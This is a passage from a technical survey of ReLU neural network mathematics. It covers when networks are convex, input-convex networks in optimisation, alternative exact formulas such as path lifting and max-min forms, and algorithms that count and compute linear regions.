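*Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) works out when a ReLU network is convex by looking at places where exactly one unit switches. In a network with one hidden layer, let unit j receive uⱼ·x + cⱼ and have output weight vⱼ. When the input crosses the unit's hyperplane from the off side to the on side, the network's gradient changes by vⱼuⱼ. Since uⱼ·x increases along this crossing, the function bends upward there if vⱼ > 0 and downward if vⱼ < 0.

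If every unit has a nonzero uⱼ and no two units share a hyperplane, the network is therefore convex exactly when all its output weights are non-negative. If several units share a hyperplane, their folds add up, and the condition becomes

Σ vⱼ|uⱼ| ≥ 0

for each hyperplane, where the sum runs over the units that fold there and |uⱼ| is the length of uⱼ. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no fold at all. Merging units that share a hyperplane turns any convex network with one hidden layer into an input-convex network of the same width or less, although it may need a direct connection to the output. With one hidden layer, then, the sign restriction costs nothing.

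With two hidden layers, let wᵢⱼ be the weight from first-layer unit j to second-layer unit i, and vᵢ the output weight of unit i. A second-layer unit that switches alone somewhere must again have vᵢ ≥ 0. When first-layer unit j switches alone, the change reaches the output through every second-layer unit that is on, so convexity requires

Σ vᵢwᵢⱼ ≥ 0, summed over the second-layer units that are on.

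This condition must hold at every input where only unit j switches. A negative weight wᵢⱼ doesn't violate it if the contributions of other active units always outweigh that weight's contribution.

Gagneux and colleagues' example has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units. With r₁ = ReLU(x₁) and r₂ = ReLU(x₂), it computes

f = ReLU(−r₁ + r₂ − 1) + ReLU(2r₁ + r₂ − 0.5).

Only the weight −1 on r₁ could cause a downward fold, and r₁ switches on the line x₁ = 0:

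| Part of the line x₁ = 0 | Second-layer units that are on | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ below 0.5 | neither | 0 |
| x₂ from 0.5 to 1 | second | 2 |
| x₂ above 1 | both | −1 + 2 = 1 |

The sum would be −1 if only the first unit were on, but this never happens, because the second unit's weighted sum is always larger than the first's. The function is therefore convex, and it must be a single maximum. Since the first unit is on only when the second is,

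f = max(0, 2r₁ + r₂ − 0.5, r₁ + 2r₂ − 1.5).

Expanding r₁ and r₂ and dropping the redundant terms leaves

f = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5, x₂ − 0.5, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 2x₂ − 1.5, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5).

These six terms match the function's six linear regions. The recursion instead gives a difference with G = max(0, x₁), which pruning cannot remove.

Gagneux and colleagues prove that no input-convex network with two hidden layers of two units computes f, even with direct connections. In the main case of their proof, the folds of f force the first-layer units to switch between on and off along the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. One second-layer unit must produce the fold that runs along x₂ = 1 for negative x₁ and turns upward along x₂ = x₁ + 1 for positive x₁. If the unit is on above this fold, the bend requires a negative weight. If it is on below the fold, it contributes several different affine pieces where f is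 zero, and a direct connection cannot cancel them all. Park and Kim's chain avoids this problem with a different architecture, computing f with five hidden layers of one unit each.

### Checking a given network

The condition extends to any depth. For each hidden unit, add up the weight products along every path from that unit to the output on which all later units are on. Gagneux and colleagues prove that the network is convex exactly when this sum is non-negative wherever the unit switches alone. Their theorem assumes that every hidden unit switches alone somewhere, and that every fold of the function comes from a single unit switching. They expect a slightly modified version of this assumption to hold for almost every network.

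We can compute the required sum without listing the paths. We record which units are on at the chosen input, set all later biases to zero, and send the number 1 forward from the unit being checked, keeping each later unit on or off as recorded. The output is the sum.

The hard part is finding every activation pattern that occurs along the folds. Gagneux and colleagues use an existing algorithm that extracts the edges of the regions on a bounded domain, so their program checks convexity only on that domain.

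They tested the program on random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to seven units, drawing 10,000 sets of weights and biases for each architecture. With two units per layer, a network satisfies the sign restriction if six weights are all non-negative, which has probability 1/64 (about 1.6%). About four times as many networks were convex, and this ratio grew with width. Some of the convex networks that violate the restriction may still compute functions that an input-convex network of the same architecture can compute.

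An efficient convexity test for all networks is unlikely to exist. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a network g is positive at any input, which is NP-hard even when g has one hidden layer. A convexity test for networks with two hidden layers would solve this problem. If g(0) > 0, the answer is yes. Otherwise, −ReLU(g) is 0 at the origin and never positive. A convex function on the whole space that is bounded above must be constant, so −ReLU(g) is convex exactly when g is never positive. For networks with one hidden layer, convexity is easy to test by checking the sums for each hyperplane.

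### What convexity makes easier

The necessary terms of a single maximum match its linear regions. Another advantage is that any local minimum is also a global minimum, which a linear program can find.

Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, compare this with the usual method for ReLU networks, which needs a yes-or-no variable for every unit. For an input-convex network, two inequalities per unit are enough:

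zₖ₊₁ ≥ Wₖzₖ + Uₖx + bₖ and zₖ₊₁ ≥ 0.

The linear program's inequalities allow each z to be larger than the true ReLU output. But lowering every z to its smallest permitted value, layer by layer, never raises the network's output, because the later weights are non-negative. Minimising the output therefore gives the correct value. This argument fails if a later weight is negative. In the tent network h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃, the inequalities set no upper limit on h₂, so the output can decrease without bound in the linear program, although the tent's minimum is 0.

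The inequalities only ensure that the output y is at least f(x). If the network is part of a larger problem whose objective favors a high y, the solution may have y above f(x). For inputs restricted to a box, Liu and colleagues add an upper bound computed from the values of f at the box's corners, and split the box into smaller ones until the bounds agree. This works well only while the number of corners, 2ᵈ for d inputs, is manageable. In case studies on food aid, oil wells and wine blending, input-convex networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ReLU networks and led to faster solutions.

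Convexity also makes it easier to measure how sensitive a network is to its inputs. Froese and colleagues show that the largest possible ratio of |f(x) − f(y)| to the sum of the coordinate differences |xᵢ − yᵢ| can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks, but is NP-hard to compute for general ReLU networks. Along any line, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so the steepest slope in a given direction occurs far out in that direction, where the biases no longer affect it. The largest ratio is therefore the largest output of the network, with all biases set to zero, at the 2d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0.

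An input-convex network cannot compute a non-convex function, even one as simple as the tent. It can fit a concave function if you negate the data first. Training usually enforces convexity by setting negative weights to zero after each update, which can slow learning. When the shape of the data is unknown, Liu and colleagues suggest training three small networks: an ordinary one on the data, an input-convex one on the same data, and an input-convex one on the negated data. If either input-convex network is nearly as accurate as the ordinary one, the restriction does little harm.

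## What other exact formulas are there, and what does each give up?

The difference form has one fixed list of terms for each architecture, but the lists are enormous, and the coefficients are polynomials in the positive and negative parts of the weights, not in the weights themselves. Of the several other exact formulas, some have coefficients that are polynomials in the weights and some are far shorter, but each lacks something that the difference form has.

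### One affine function per activation pattern

While the activation pattern stays fixed, ReLU only multiplies each weighted sum by 1 or 0. Let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The slope of a network with d hidden layers and an affine output is then

W₍d+1₎ D₍d₎ W₍d₎ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Multiplying this out gives the slope for each input as a sum over all paths from that input to the output whose units are all on. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it. The constant is the same kind of sum over paths that start at a bias. Gagneux and colleagues start from the one-hidden-layer version of this formula when they work out which networks are convex.

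The tent network with a ReLU at the output has h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and t = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂). For x between 1 and 2, all three units are on. The weights multiply to 1 · 1 = 1 along the path through h₁ and to 1 · (−2) = −2 along the path through h₂, so the slope is their sum, −1. The bias −1 of h₂ contributes (−1) · (−2) = 2, which gives the correct piece, 2 − x.

With letters, the slope is v₁u₁ + v₂u₂, a true polynomial in the weights whatever their signs.

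The weakness is that the formula gives up to 2ˢ affine functions for s units, but no way to choose between them. Taking the largest would be wrong. At x = 1.5, the pattern with only h₁ and the output unit on gives 1.5, while the network outputs 0.5. Each affine function therefore needs a list of inequalities that describe where it applies, one for each unit:

| Units that are on | Affine function | Inequalities | Where they hold |
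|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | x ≤ 0, x − 1 ≤ 0, 0 ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0 |
| h₁ and t | x | x > 0, x − 1 ≤ 0, x > 0 | 0 < x ≤ 1 |
| all three | 2 − x | x > 0, x − 1 > 0, 2 − x > 0 | 1 < x < 2 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | x > 0, x − 1 > 0, 2 − x ≤ 0 | x ≥ 2 |

The other four patterns have contradictory inequalities, so no input produces them. Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, write out the inequalities for any depth. Start with A₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁, and continue with

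Aₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁Aₖ₋₁, cₖ = WₖDₖ₋₁cₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

The weighted sums that enter layer k are then Aₖx + cₖ, which must be positive for the units that are on and at most zero for the others. The coefficients of these inequalities are also polynomials in the weights and biases. In the difference form, taking the two maxima replaces all these inequalities.

### Path lifting

The products of weights do not depend on the input, but the pattern does. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use a notation that keeps the two apart. The path lifting Φ is a vector that contains the product for every path, including the paths that start at a bias. The path-activation matrix A(x) has a row for each path, a column for each input and a last column for the biases. An entry is 1 if the path starts at that input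 (or at a bias, for the last column) and all its units are on. All other entries are 0. The output of the network is

Φ · A(x)(x, 1),

where (x, 1) is the input with a 1 appended. For the tent network, Φ has five entries:

| Path | Entry of Φ | On at x = 0.5 | On at x = 1.5 | On at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, h₁, t | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| x, h₂, t | −2 | no | yes | no |
| bias of h₁, t | 0 | yes | yes | no |
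| bias of h₂, t | 2 | no | yes | no |
| bias of t | 0 | yes | yes | no |

At x = 1.5 the output is (1 − 2) · 1.5 + 2 = 0.5. For a fixed pattern, the output is linear in Φ but a high-degree polynomial in the weights.

The path lifting is much shorter than the list of patterns. A network with three hidden layers of 10 units and an affine output has 1,000 entries for each input and 1,111 for the biases, so with two inputs it has 3,111 entries, compared with 2³⁰ conceivable patterns. Large networks have too many paths to list, but the sum of the absolute values in Φ can be computed in one forward pass. If every weight and bias is replaced by its absolute value and every input is set to 1, the output is this sum, because each path adds the absolute value of its product. For the tent network this gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 2 and an output of 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, which matches the table. Gonon and colleagues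 computed the sum for the image classifier ResNet-18 in 15 milliseconds on a GPU.

The signs of the weights still matter when two networks are compared. Suppose two networks have the same architecture and no weight or bias has opposite signs in the two. Gonon and colleagues prove that their outputs at x differ by at most

max(|x₁|, …, |xₙ|, 1) · ‖Φ − Φ′‖₁,

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of Φ and Φ′. Without the condition on signs, the bound fails. The functions ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) both have a single path with the product 1, so Φ = Φ′, but at x = 1 the first function is 1 and the second is 0. Φ alone does not determine the function, because the same product can belong to a unit that is on for positive x or to one that is on for negative x.

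Pruning satisfies the condition, since it only sets weights to zero. It also never increases the absolute value of a product, so the distance between Φ and Φ′ is the difference between their sums of absolute values. Removing the connection from h₂ in the tent network lowers the sum from 5 to 1, so the output changes by at most 4 · max(|x|, 1). At x = 3, this bound is 12, and the output changes from 0 to 3.

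### A maximum of minima

The max–min form needs no separate inequalities. It sorts affine functions into groups, takes the minimum of each group, and then takes the largest of these minima. For the tent,

t(x) = max(0, min(x, 2 − x)).

The tent can also be written as max(0, min(x, 2 − x)), which takes the minimum within each group of affine functions and then the maximum across groups. One group contains only 0 and the other contains x and 2 − x. These are the affine pieces of the tent itself, unlike the terms of the difference form. Ovchinnikov's theorem guarantees such a form for every piecewise-linear function but does not give the groups in terms of a network's weights. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) builds the groups layer by layer for networks without biases, and the same rules also work with biases.

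To apply ReLU, add a group that contains only 0.

To multiply by a positive number, multiply every function by it and keep the groups. A negative number turns the maximum of minima into a minimum of maxima. The distributive law turns it back, but the groups change. For the tent,

−t(x) = min(0, max(−x, x − 2)) = max(min(0, −x), min(0, x − 2)).

Each new group takes one function from each old group, so ten groups of two functions can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups of up to ten. In the difference form, multiplying by −1 only swaps F and G.

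The sum of two max–min forms is another max–min form, with one group for each pair of groups, one from each form. Each new group contains all sums of one function from each group in its pair. This works because the choices in the two forms are independent, so the maxima and minima can be taken separately.

For the tent, these rules give h₁ the groups {x} and {0}, and −2h₂ = min(2 − 2x, 0) the single group {2 − 2x, 0}. Adding h₁ and −2h₂ gives the groups {2 − x, x} and {2 − 2x, 0}, and the output ReLU adds {0}. The group {2 − 2x, 0} is redundant because its minimum is never above 0, and removing it leaves the form above.

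If the weight of h₂ changes from −2 to 2, the unit contributes max(2x − 2, 0), which has two groups of one function each, and the sum has the four groups {3x − 2}, {x}, {2x − 2} and {0}. For both weights, the four functions are x + v₂(x − 1), x, v₂(x − 1) and 0, with v₂ = −2 or 2. Their coefficients are polynomials in v₂ itself, so the sign change affects only how the functions are grouped. In the difference form, the index sets don't depend on the signs of the weights, but the expressions for the coefficients do.

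Chen and colleagues' theorem lists 2ˢ linear functions for a network with s hidden units, one for each conceivable activation pattern. With one hidden layer, the rules give exactly these functions. With more layers they give more, because two units in the same layer may use different patterns for the layers below. We can delete similar inconsistent labels from the difference form, but removing a function from one of the theorem's minima may raise that minimum. The published proof therefore does not establish the count of 2ˢ for deeper networks. Two networks with the same architecture have the same groups if no weight is positive in one and negative in the other.

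The game of Gaubert and Vlassopoulos avoids this. Each player makes one "on" or "off" choice per unit, and the network's output is the maximum over one player's choices of the minimum over the other's. So 2ˢ groups of 2ˢ functions, 4ˢ in all, are enough at any depth. The groups don't depend on the signs of the weights, but the coefficients do, because they are again polynomials in w⁺ and w⁻.

### Learning a network from examples

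Chen and colleagues needed the shared groups for a theorem about learning. A learner receives random inputs together with the outputs of an unknown network, and has to produce a network with nearly the same outputs. The theorem assumes that

- the n inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the outputs contain no noise,
- the network has no biases, d hidden layers and s hidden units,
- the first weight matrix has rank k, so only k directions of the input matter,
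- the output changes by at most Λ times the distance between two inputs (its Lipschitz constant is at most Λ),
- no weight matrix stretches any vector by more than a factor B.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a ReLU network with mean squared error below ε. It needs

n · log(1/δ) · exp(poly(k, s, Λ/ε)) · B^O(dk)

examples, and its running time, up to logarithmic factors, is

n² · log(1/δ) · exp(poly(k, s, Λ/ε)) · B^O(dks²),

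where poly stands for some polynomial. The time is only quadratic in the number of inputs, but exponential in the size of the network. Using 4ˢ functions instead of 2ˢ does not change the form of these bounds.

The hard part is finding the k relevant directions. The algorithm first keeps only the examples whose output exceeds a threshold τ in absolute value. The remaining inputs still look Gaussian in irrelevant directions but are more spread out in some relevant direction, which a matrix calculation finds. To find another direction, the algorithm guesses how the output depends on the directions already found, subtracts that guess from the output, and keeps the examples where the remainder is large. The right guess isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries every network whose weights lie on a fine grid.

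This works only if a guess close to the right one selects nearly the same examples. Suppose two functions have max–min forms with m functions grouped in the same way, and corresponding functions differ in slope by at most η. Then the probability that one of the two exceeds τ and the other does not is at most of order ηm²/τ. The proof replaces the m functions one at a time. Each replacement can move the max–min form only between the old and new values of the replaced function, so the form can cross τ only if that function does.

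It matters that this bound is proportional to η, because with a bound proportional to √η, the error would grow from η to √η to the fourth root of η as the algorithm finds more directions, and the first direction would need accuracy doubly exponential in k. A grid point close to a tiny positive weight may also be negative, which would violate the condition on signs. The algorithm avoids this by setting tiny weights on the grid to zero, which agrees with either sign.

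Without the shared groups, Chen and colleagues would have only their theorem for general piecewise-linear functions. Its running time for a network is doubly exponential in s but does not depend on B.

Later work has improved the bounds. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) removes both s and B from them. For networks without biases, scaled to a mean squared output of 1, its algorithm needs n² · 2^O(k³Λ²/ε²) examples and runs in time polynomial in that number. *The Generative Leap* (2025) covers networks with biases, and for a fixed network the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to n.

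Negative output weights are a large part of the difficulty. With one hidden layer, no biases and non-negative output weights, the network is a single maximum of linear functions. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns these networks in time polynomial in the number of inputs n, the number of units s and 1/ε, where ε is the target error. If the output weights may have either sign, the best known algorithm takes time (ns/ε)^O(s), and it is not known whether a fully polynomial one exists. Methods that rely only on averages of the output multiplied by some function of the input cannot learn these mixed-sign networks in polynomial time, because positive and negative units can cancel in the averages.

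### A separate maximum for every layer

The other formulas become long because they express everything in terms of the original input. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, leave the layers separate. They call a list of max-affine functions of the same input a max-affine spline operator. A ReLU layer is one, because each of its units computes the larger of two affine functions, 0 and w·z + b, where z is the output of the previous layer. So are layers with leaky ReLU, absolute values or max pooling. The whole network is a composition of these operators. For the tent,

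t(x) = max(0, max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1)).

If the maxima are nested, each unit needs only two affine functions, whose coefficients are the weights and biases. A network with three hidden layers of 10 units therefore needs 60, plus the output. But this formula is little more than the definition of the network, and it does not show which affine functions of x the network computes.

If no weight after the first layer is negative, all the maxima combine into a single maximum of affine functions. Balestriero and Baraniuk say that a composition is a max-affine operator only if its later layers never decrease when their inputs increase. This claim is too strong, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) violates the condition but equals x, which is affine.

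When some of the later weights are negative, the choices that maximise each unit do not maximise the output. In the tent network at x = 1.5, h₂ equals x − 1 = 0.5 because this is larger than 0, and the output is 0.5. Choosing 0 for h₂ instead would give an output of 1.5. Balestriero and Baraniuk therefore describe a deep network as a greedy procedure, in which each layer maximises its own units regardless of later layers.

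Backpropagation finds the piece a·x + c that applies at a given input, where a is the gradient of the output and c is the output minus a·x. An image classifier has one such slope vector for each class, which Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret as a template matched against the image. They tested the templates on their own in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with biases but without batch normalisation. The network classified 78.5% of the test images correctly with the constants included and 66.5% with the templates alone. A network trained without any biases, whose constants are all zero, reached 76.0%, so a network can classify well without the constants if it is trained without them.

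Leaving maxima unexpanded can also change how long a calculation takes. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, considers how to test whether a point is a local minimum. For a function of n inputs written in max–min form with N bits, the test takes time N^O(n). For a difference of two convex functions written with nested sums and maxima, the exponent still depends only on n for each fixed depth of nesting, but it may grow with that depth. The test is not always faster for the max–min form, since nested formulas can be much shorter.

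### Three layers with infinite weights

Villani and Schoots turn the list of pieces and regions into a network with three hidden layers. The first layer computes how far the input violates each inequality that bounds a region. The second adds up the violations for each region, so the total is zero inside the region and positive outside. The third subtracts infinity times each region's total from its piece, with the convention ∞ · 0 = 0, so only the correct piece contributes to the output. A large finite weight would not work, because the violation can be arbitrarily small just outside a region. The construction fails on the boundaries between regions. At x = 1, the tent's pieces x and 2 − x both have zero violations, so the network adds them and outputs 2 instead of 1. Finding all the regions takes time exponential in the number of units, and took about 100 seconds for random networks with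 only six and five units in the first two of three hidden layers.

### Comparison

The table is for a network with s hidden ReLU units and an affine output. For the difference form, the table gives the number of terms left after deleting inconsistent labels.

| Formula | Number of terms | Coefficients | What the indices depend on | Can the value be read off directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference form | at most 2ˢ in each maximum | polynomials in w⁺, w⁻ and the biases | architecture | yes, by subtracting two maxima |
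| Activation patterns | at most 2ˢ affine functions | polynomials in the weights and biases | architecture, but the weights decide where each function applies | no, the pattern must be found first |
| Path lifting | one number per path | single products of weights and biases | architecture | no, the pattern must be found first |
| Max–min form | 2ˢ functions for one hidden layer, more for deeper networks | polynomials in the weights and biases | architecture and signs of the weights | yes |
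| One maximum per unit, layer by layer | 2s affine functions | the weights and biases themselves | architecture | yes, one layer at a time |
| Three layers with infinite weights | one affine function per region, plus the inequalities | finite numbers and ∞ | all weights and biases | yes, except on boundaries |

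## How are the linear regions of an actual network computed?

A difference form lists affine functions but not the parts of the input space where the network equals each difference of terms. Finding these parts requires solving many small linear programs. Existing software does this exactly for networks with few inputs and up to roughly a hundred hidden units. Proofs show that no method can be fast for every network unless P = NP.

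### Intersecting the regions of F and G

Lezeau and colleagues start from a difference form F − G whose pruned lists have s and t terms, each the largest on its own full-dimensional polyhedron. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Intersect every polyhedron of F with every polyhedron of G.
2. Keep the intersections that are full-dimensional.
3. On each of these, subtract the term of G from the term of F, which gives the network's piece there.
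4. Join intersections that have the same piece and share a wall, meaning a common boundary of dimension n − 1 for n inputs.

Take max(0, x, y, x + y) − max(0, x), which pruning alone cannot shorten. The polyhedra of F are the four quadrants, and those of G are the half-planes x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. Of the eight intersections, four are full-dimensional:

| Intersection | F | G | F − G |
|---|---|---|---|
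| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 | x | x | 0 |
| x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | y | 0 | y |
| x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | x + y | x | y |

The two quadrants with piece 0 share half of the y-axis as a wall, so they join into the half-plane y ≤ 0. The other two join into y ≥ 0. This leaves two regions, the linear regions of max(0, y).

The algorithm joins two polyhedra only if they share a wall. In that case, a small ball around a point in the middle of the wall lies inside their union, so a path can cross from one interior to the other. If they meet in anything smaller, no such ball exists. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on two quadrants that meet only at the origin, so the algorithm keeps them separate.

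There are st intersections, and the last step compares them in pairs, so the algorithm needs at most (st)² checks of polyhedra. For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 10 units, F and G can have up to 175,616 necessary terms each. At that maximum, st would be about 3 · 10¹⁰ and (st)² about 10²¹. Nearly all of this work would be wasted, because at most 175,616 of the 30 billion intersections are full-dimensional. The units cut the plane into at most that many parts, and every full-dimensional intersection contains at least one of them.

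### Working layer by layer

The layerwise version of the algorithm keeps a list of polyhedra instead of expanding the formula. For each polyhedron, it stores the affine functions that the current layer's outputs equal there. The list starts with only the whole input space. For each entry, the algorithm substitutes the affine functions into the next layer, so every unit becomes max(0, a·x + b) with known a and b. It then cuts the polyhedron wherever a·x + b = 0 for one of these units and keeps the full-dimensional parts. It joins neighbouring polyhedra only once, after the last layer.

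For the trench s(x) = ReLU(1 − 2t(x)), where t is the tent, the list develops like this:

| After | Intervals and outputs |
|---|---|
| first hidden layer | below 0: (0, 0); 0 to 1: (x, 0); above 1: (x, x − 1) |
| tent unit | below 0: 0; 0 to 1: x; 1 to 2: 2 − x; above 2: 0 |
| trench unit | below 0: 1; 0 to 0.5: 1 − 2x; 0.5 to 1: 0; 1 to 1.5: 0; 1.5 to 2: 2x − 3; above 2: 1 |

The last step joins the two middle intervals, which leaves five regions. The unmerged difference form of this small network has 64 + 32 terms, while the layerwise list never has more than six entries.

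Lezeau and colleagues' library for the Julia language, TropicalNN.jl, contains both versions. It can compute with floating-point numbers or with exact fractions.

### Following activation patterns

A program can also find the regions without any difference form. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start from the activation pattern at some input and the inequalities, one per hidden unit, that describe where it holds. Some of these inequalities are redundant, so for each unit a linear program loosens that unit's inequality and checks whether any point satisfies the others but violates the original. If so, the inequality forms a wall of the region, and switching the unit gives the pattern of the neighbour on the other side. The search adds each new pattern to a queue, repeats these steps for every pattern in it, and stops when the queue is empty.

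This search reaches every region because a straight line connects any two regions, and shifting the line slightly makes it cross one wall at a time. For almost all weights, crossing a wall switches exactly one unit.

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. For each polyhedron from the previous layer, the program first finds which units of the next layer switch inside it. These units divide the polyhedron into parts, and the program moves from one part to the next through neighbours. It works on a bounded set of inputs, usually the box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

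Neither method merges neighbouring activation patterns that share the same affine piece, so both count patterns rather than linear regions. For the trench, both methods count six instead of five. Wei and colleagues define their regions as maximal connected sets on which the network is affine, but their algorithm has no step that merges patterns into such sets.

### The largest networks so far

| Source | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions |
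|---|---|---|---|
| Lezeau and colleagues | 2 | one of 60 units | about 1,800 |
| Lezeau and colleagues | 784 | two of 8 units | more than 10,000 |
| Wei and colleagues | 5 | one of 64 units | 2,149,855 in the box |
| Wei and colleagues | 4 | four of 32 units | 2,294,901 in the box |
| Gaines and Bi | 5 | four of 16 units | about 5 million |

Lezeau and colleagues needed tens of seconds for the network with 60 units and on the order of 1,000 seconds for the one with 784 inputs, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second problem is easier than its 784 inputs suggest because the first hidden layer has only 8 units, so the network depends on the pixels only through 8 weighted sums. Its regions are those of a network with 8 inputs, extended unchanged in the other 776 directions.

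Depth had a larger effect. The digit classifier has at most 2⁸ = 256 regions with one hidden layer of 8 units, but more than 10,000 with two such layers. At the larger widths tested, however, the one-layer and two-layer networks classified about equally well.

For a single hidden layer, the number of regions is usually known in advance. Sixty lines in general position cut the plane into 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 parts, whatever the weights. Such networks are therefore a good test of the software. With 16 units and five inputs there should always be 6,885 regions, but Gaines and Bi report an average of 6,884.87. Their search apparently missed a region in a few runs, probably because of rounding.

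A network has fewer linear regions inside a box than across the whole input space. Across the whole space, 64 units with five inputs can produce 8,303,633 regions, almost four times as many as Wei and colleagues found in their box. The region counts of two networks are therefore comparable only on the same box.

Lezeau and colleagues calculate how large a box must be to reach every region. They use the Hoffman constant of a system of linear inequalities, which is the smallest number H with this property: the distance from any point to the solution set is at most H times the largest amount by which the point violates an inequality. (Distance here means the largest difference in any coordinate.) Each full-dimensional intersection of a polyhedron of F with one of G has such a constant. Let H be the largest of them. The origin violates the inequalities by at most the gap between the largest and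 smallest terms at x = 0, taken in F or in G, whichever gap is larger. Every region therefore has a point whose coordinates all lie between −R and R, where

R = H · (the larger gap).

For the tent, the terms of F at x = 0 are 0, 0 and −2, and those of G are 0 and −2, so both gaps are 2. Within each list, the slopes of different terms differ by at least 1, so H = 1 and R = 2. The box from −2 to 2 is the smallest that works, since the last region begins at x = 2.

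The bound is less useful for bigger networks. Computing H exactly is NP-hard in general, and the library's quickly computed upper bound can be very loose. For random difference forms with two inputs and lists of seven and eight terms, it was too high by about 20,000 on average. H also depends on the chosen difference form, not only on the function.

### What the lists show

Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most 2n neighbours, where n is the number of inputs. With two inputs, regions have at most four sides on average, however wide or deep the network is.

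The proof adds the units one at a time, layer by layer. Suppose the units so far produce N regions and M walls. The new unit switches along a bent surface made of w flat pieces, which meet each other along e edges. Each flat piece splits one region in two, so there are now N + w regions. Each edge splits an existing wall, and the flat pieces are themselves walls, so there are now M + e + w walls. Assume that M ≤ nN held before, and that the same claim holds one dimension lower, so that e ≤ (n − 1)w. Then

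M + e + w ≤ nN + (n − 1)w + w = n(N + w).

The base case of the induction holds because k intervals on a line have only k − 1 points between them. Every wall belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours per region is twice the number of walls divided by the number of regions. This average is at most 2n, where n is the number of inputs. In the networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, the measured average was 9.80, just below the limit of 10.

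They also show that the number of walls between the two regions farthest apart is at most (m + 1)^ℓ for a network with ℓ hidden layers of at most m units, regardless of the number of inputs. For four layers of 16 units, this bound is 83,521, but the measured values were much smaller, at about 76 walls with four inputs and 71 with five. The number of regions rose from about 620,000 with four inputs to 5 million with five.

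Gaines and Bi then looked at where training data lie. They used one network trained on California house prices and the last few layers of two image classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Those layers took hidden representations with 5 and 10 dimensions as input. They listed every region for the MNIST layers but stopped the other two searches after 8 million regions. Regions that contained training points tended to have more neighbours than other regions, often more than 2n.

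Gaines and Bi do not establish the reason. Sampling may explain part of it, because a data point is more likely to fall into a large region, and large regions may tend to have more walls. Regions with data were also unbounded more often than other regions in the two classifiers, but less often in the house-price network. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its folds between the classes, while a regression network needs them at the data.

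Wei and colleagues compared networks with and without residual connections, trained to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. After 5,000 epochs, the network with four such connections had 21,263 linear regions, and the same network without them had 7,026. In five-layer networks, widening an early layer added more regions over the first 50 epochs than widening a late one.

Lezeau and colleagues followed a 10-unit network as it trained. The mean area of its bounded regions varied by several orders of magnitude because of a few very large regions, while the median stayed much steadier. Pruning removed a considerable share of the terms throughout training.

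### Six definitions and the cost of counting

The software above uses two of the six definitions of a region that Stargalla and colleagues found in the literature. In the table below, each count is at least as large as the next. The third column covers deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region, and the last covers counting the regions using memory polynomial in the network's size.

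| Definition | What it counts | More than one region? | Polynomial memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| activation region | activation patterns that occur | easy | yes |
| proper activation region | patterns that occur on a full-dimensional set | easy | yes |
| convex region | the fewest convex polyhedra, fitted face to face, with one affine function on each | NP-hard | unknown |
| open connected region | largest connected open sets on which the network is affine | NP-hard | unknown |
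| closed connected region | the same, but with closed full-dimensional sets | NP-hard | unknown |
| affine region | different pieces | NP-hard | yes |

Their paper includes a function of two variables that has seven pieces, eight closed regions and nine open regions. For convex regions, nobody knows whether there is an algorithm that always finishes with the right count, because there are infinitely many ways to choose the polyhedra.

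Counting is hard under all six definitions even with one hidden layer. The proof uses networks that add up units of the form max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ). For example,

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₃) + max(0, x₁ − x₃)

has six regions, one for each way to order three numbers. In general, the pairs (i, j) are the edges of a graph, and the number of regions is the number of ways to give every edge a direction without creating a cycle. Computing that number is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting all solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. These networks are convex, so their regions match the necessary terms of a single maximum. Merely counting the necessary terms of F is therefore #P-hard too, although testing one given term takes only a linear program.

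With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to tell whether a network has more than one linear region. Stargalla and colleagues prove this with logical formulas such as

(not x₁) and (x₁ or x₂),

where each bracket is called a clause. Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is the standard NP-complete problem, known as SAT. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For each clause, a hidden unit computes

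max(0, 1 − the sum of its entries),

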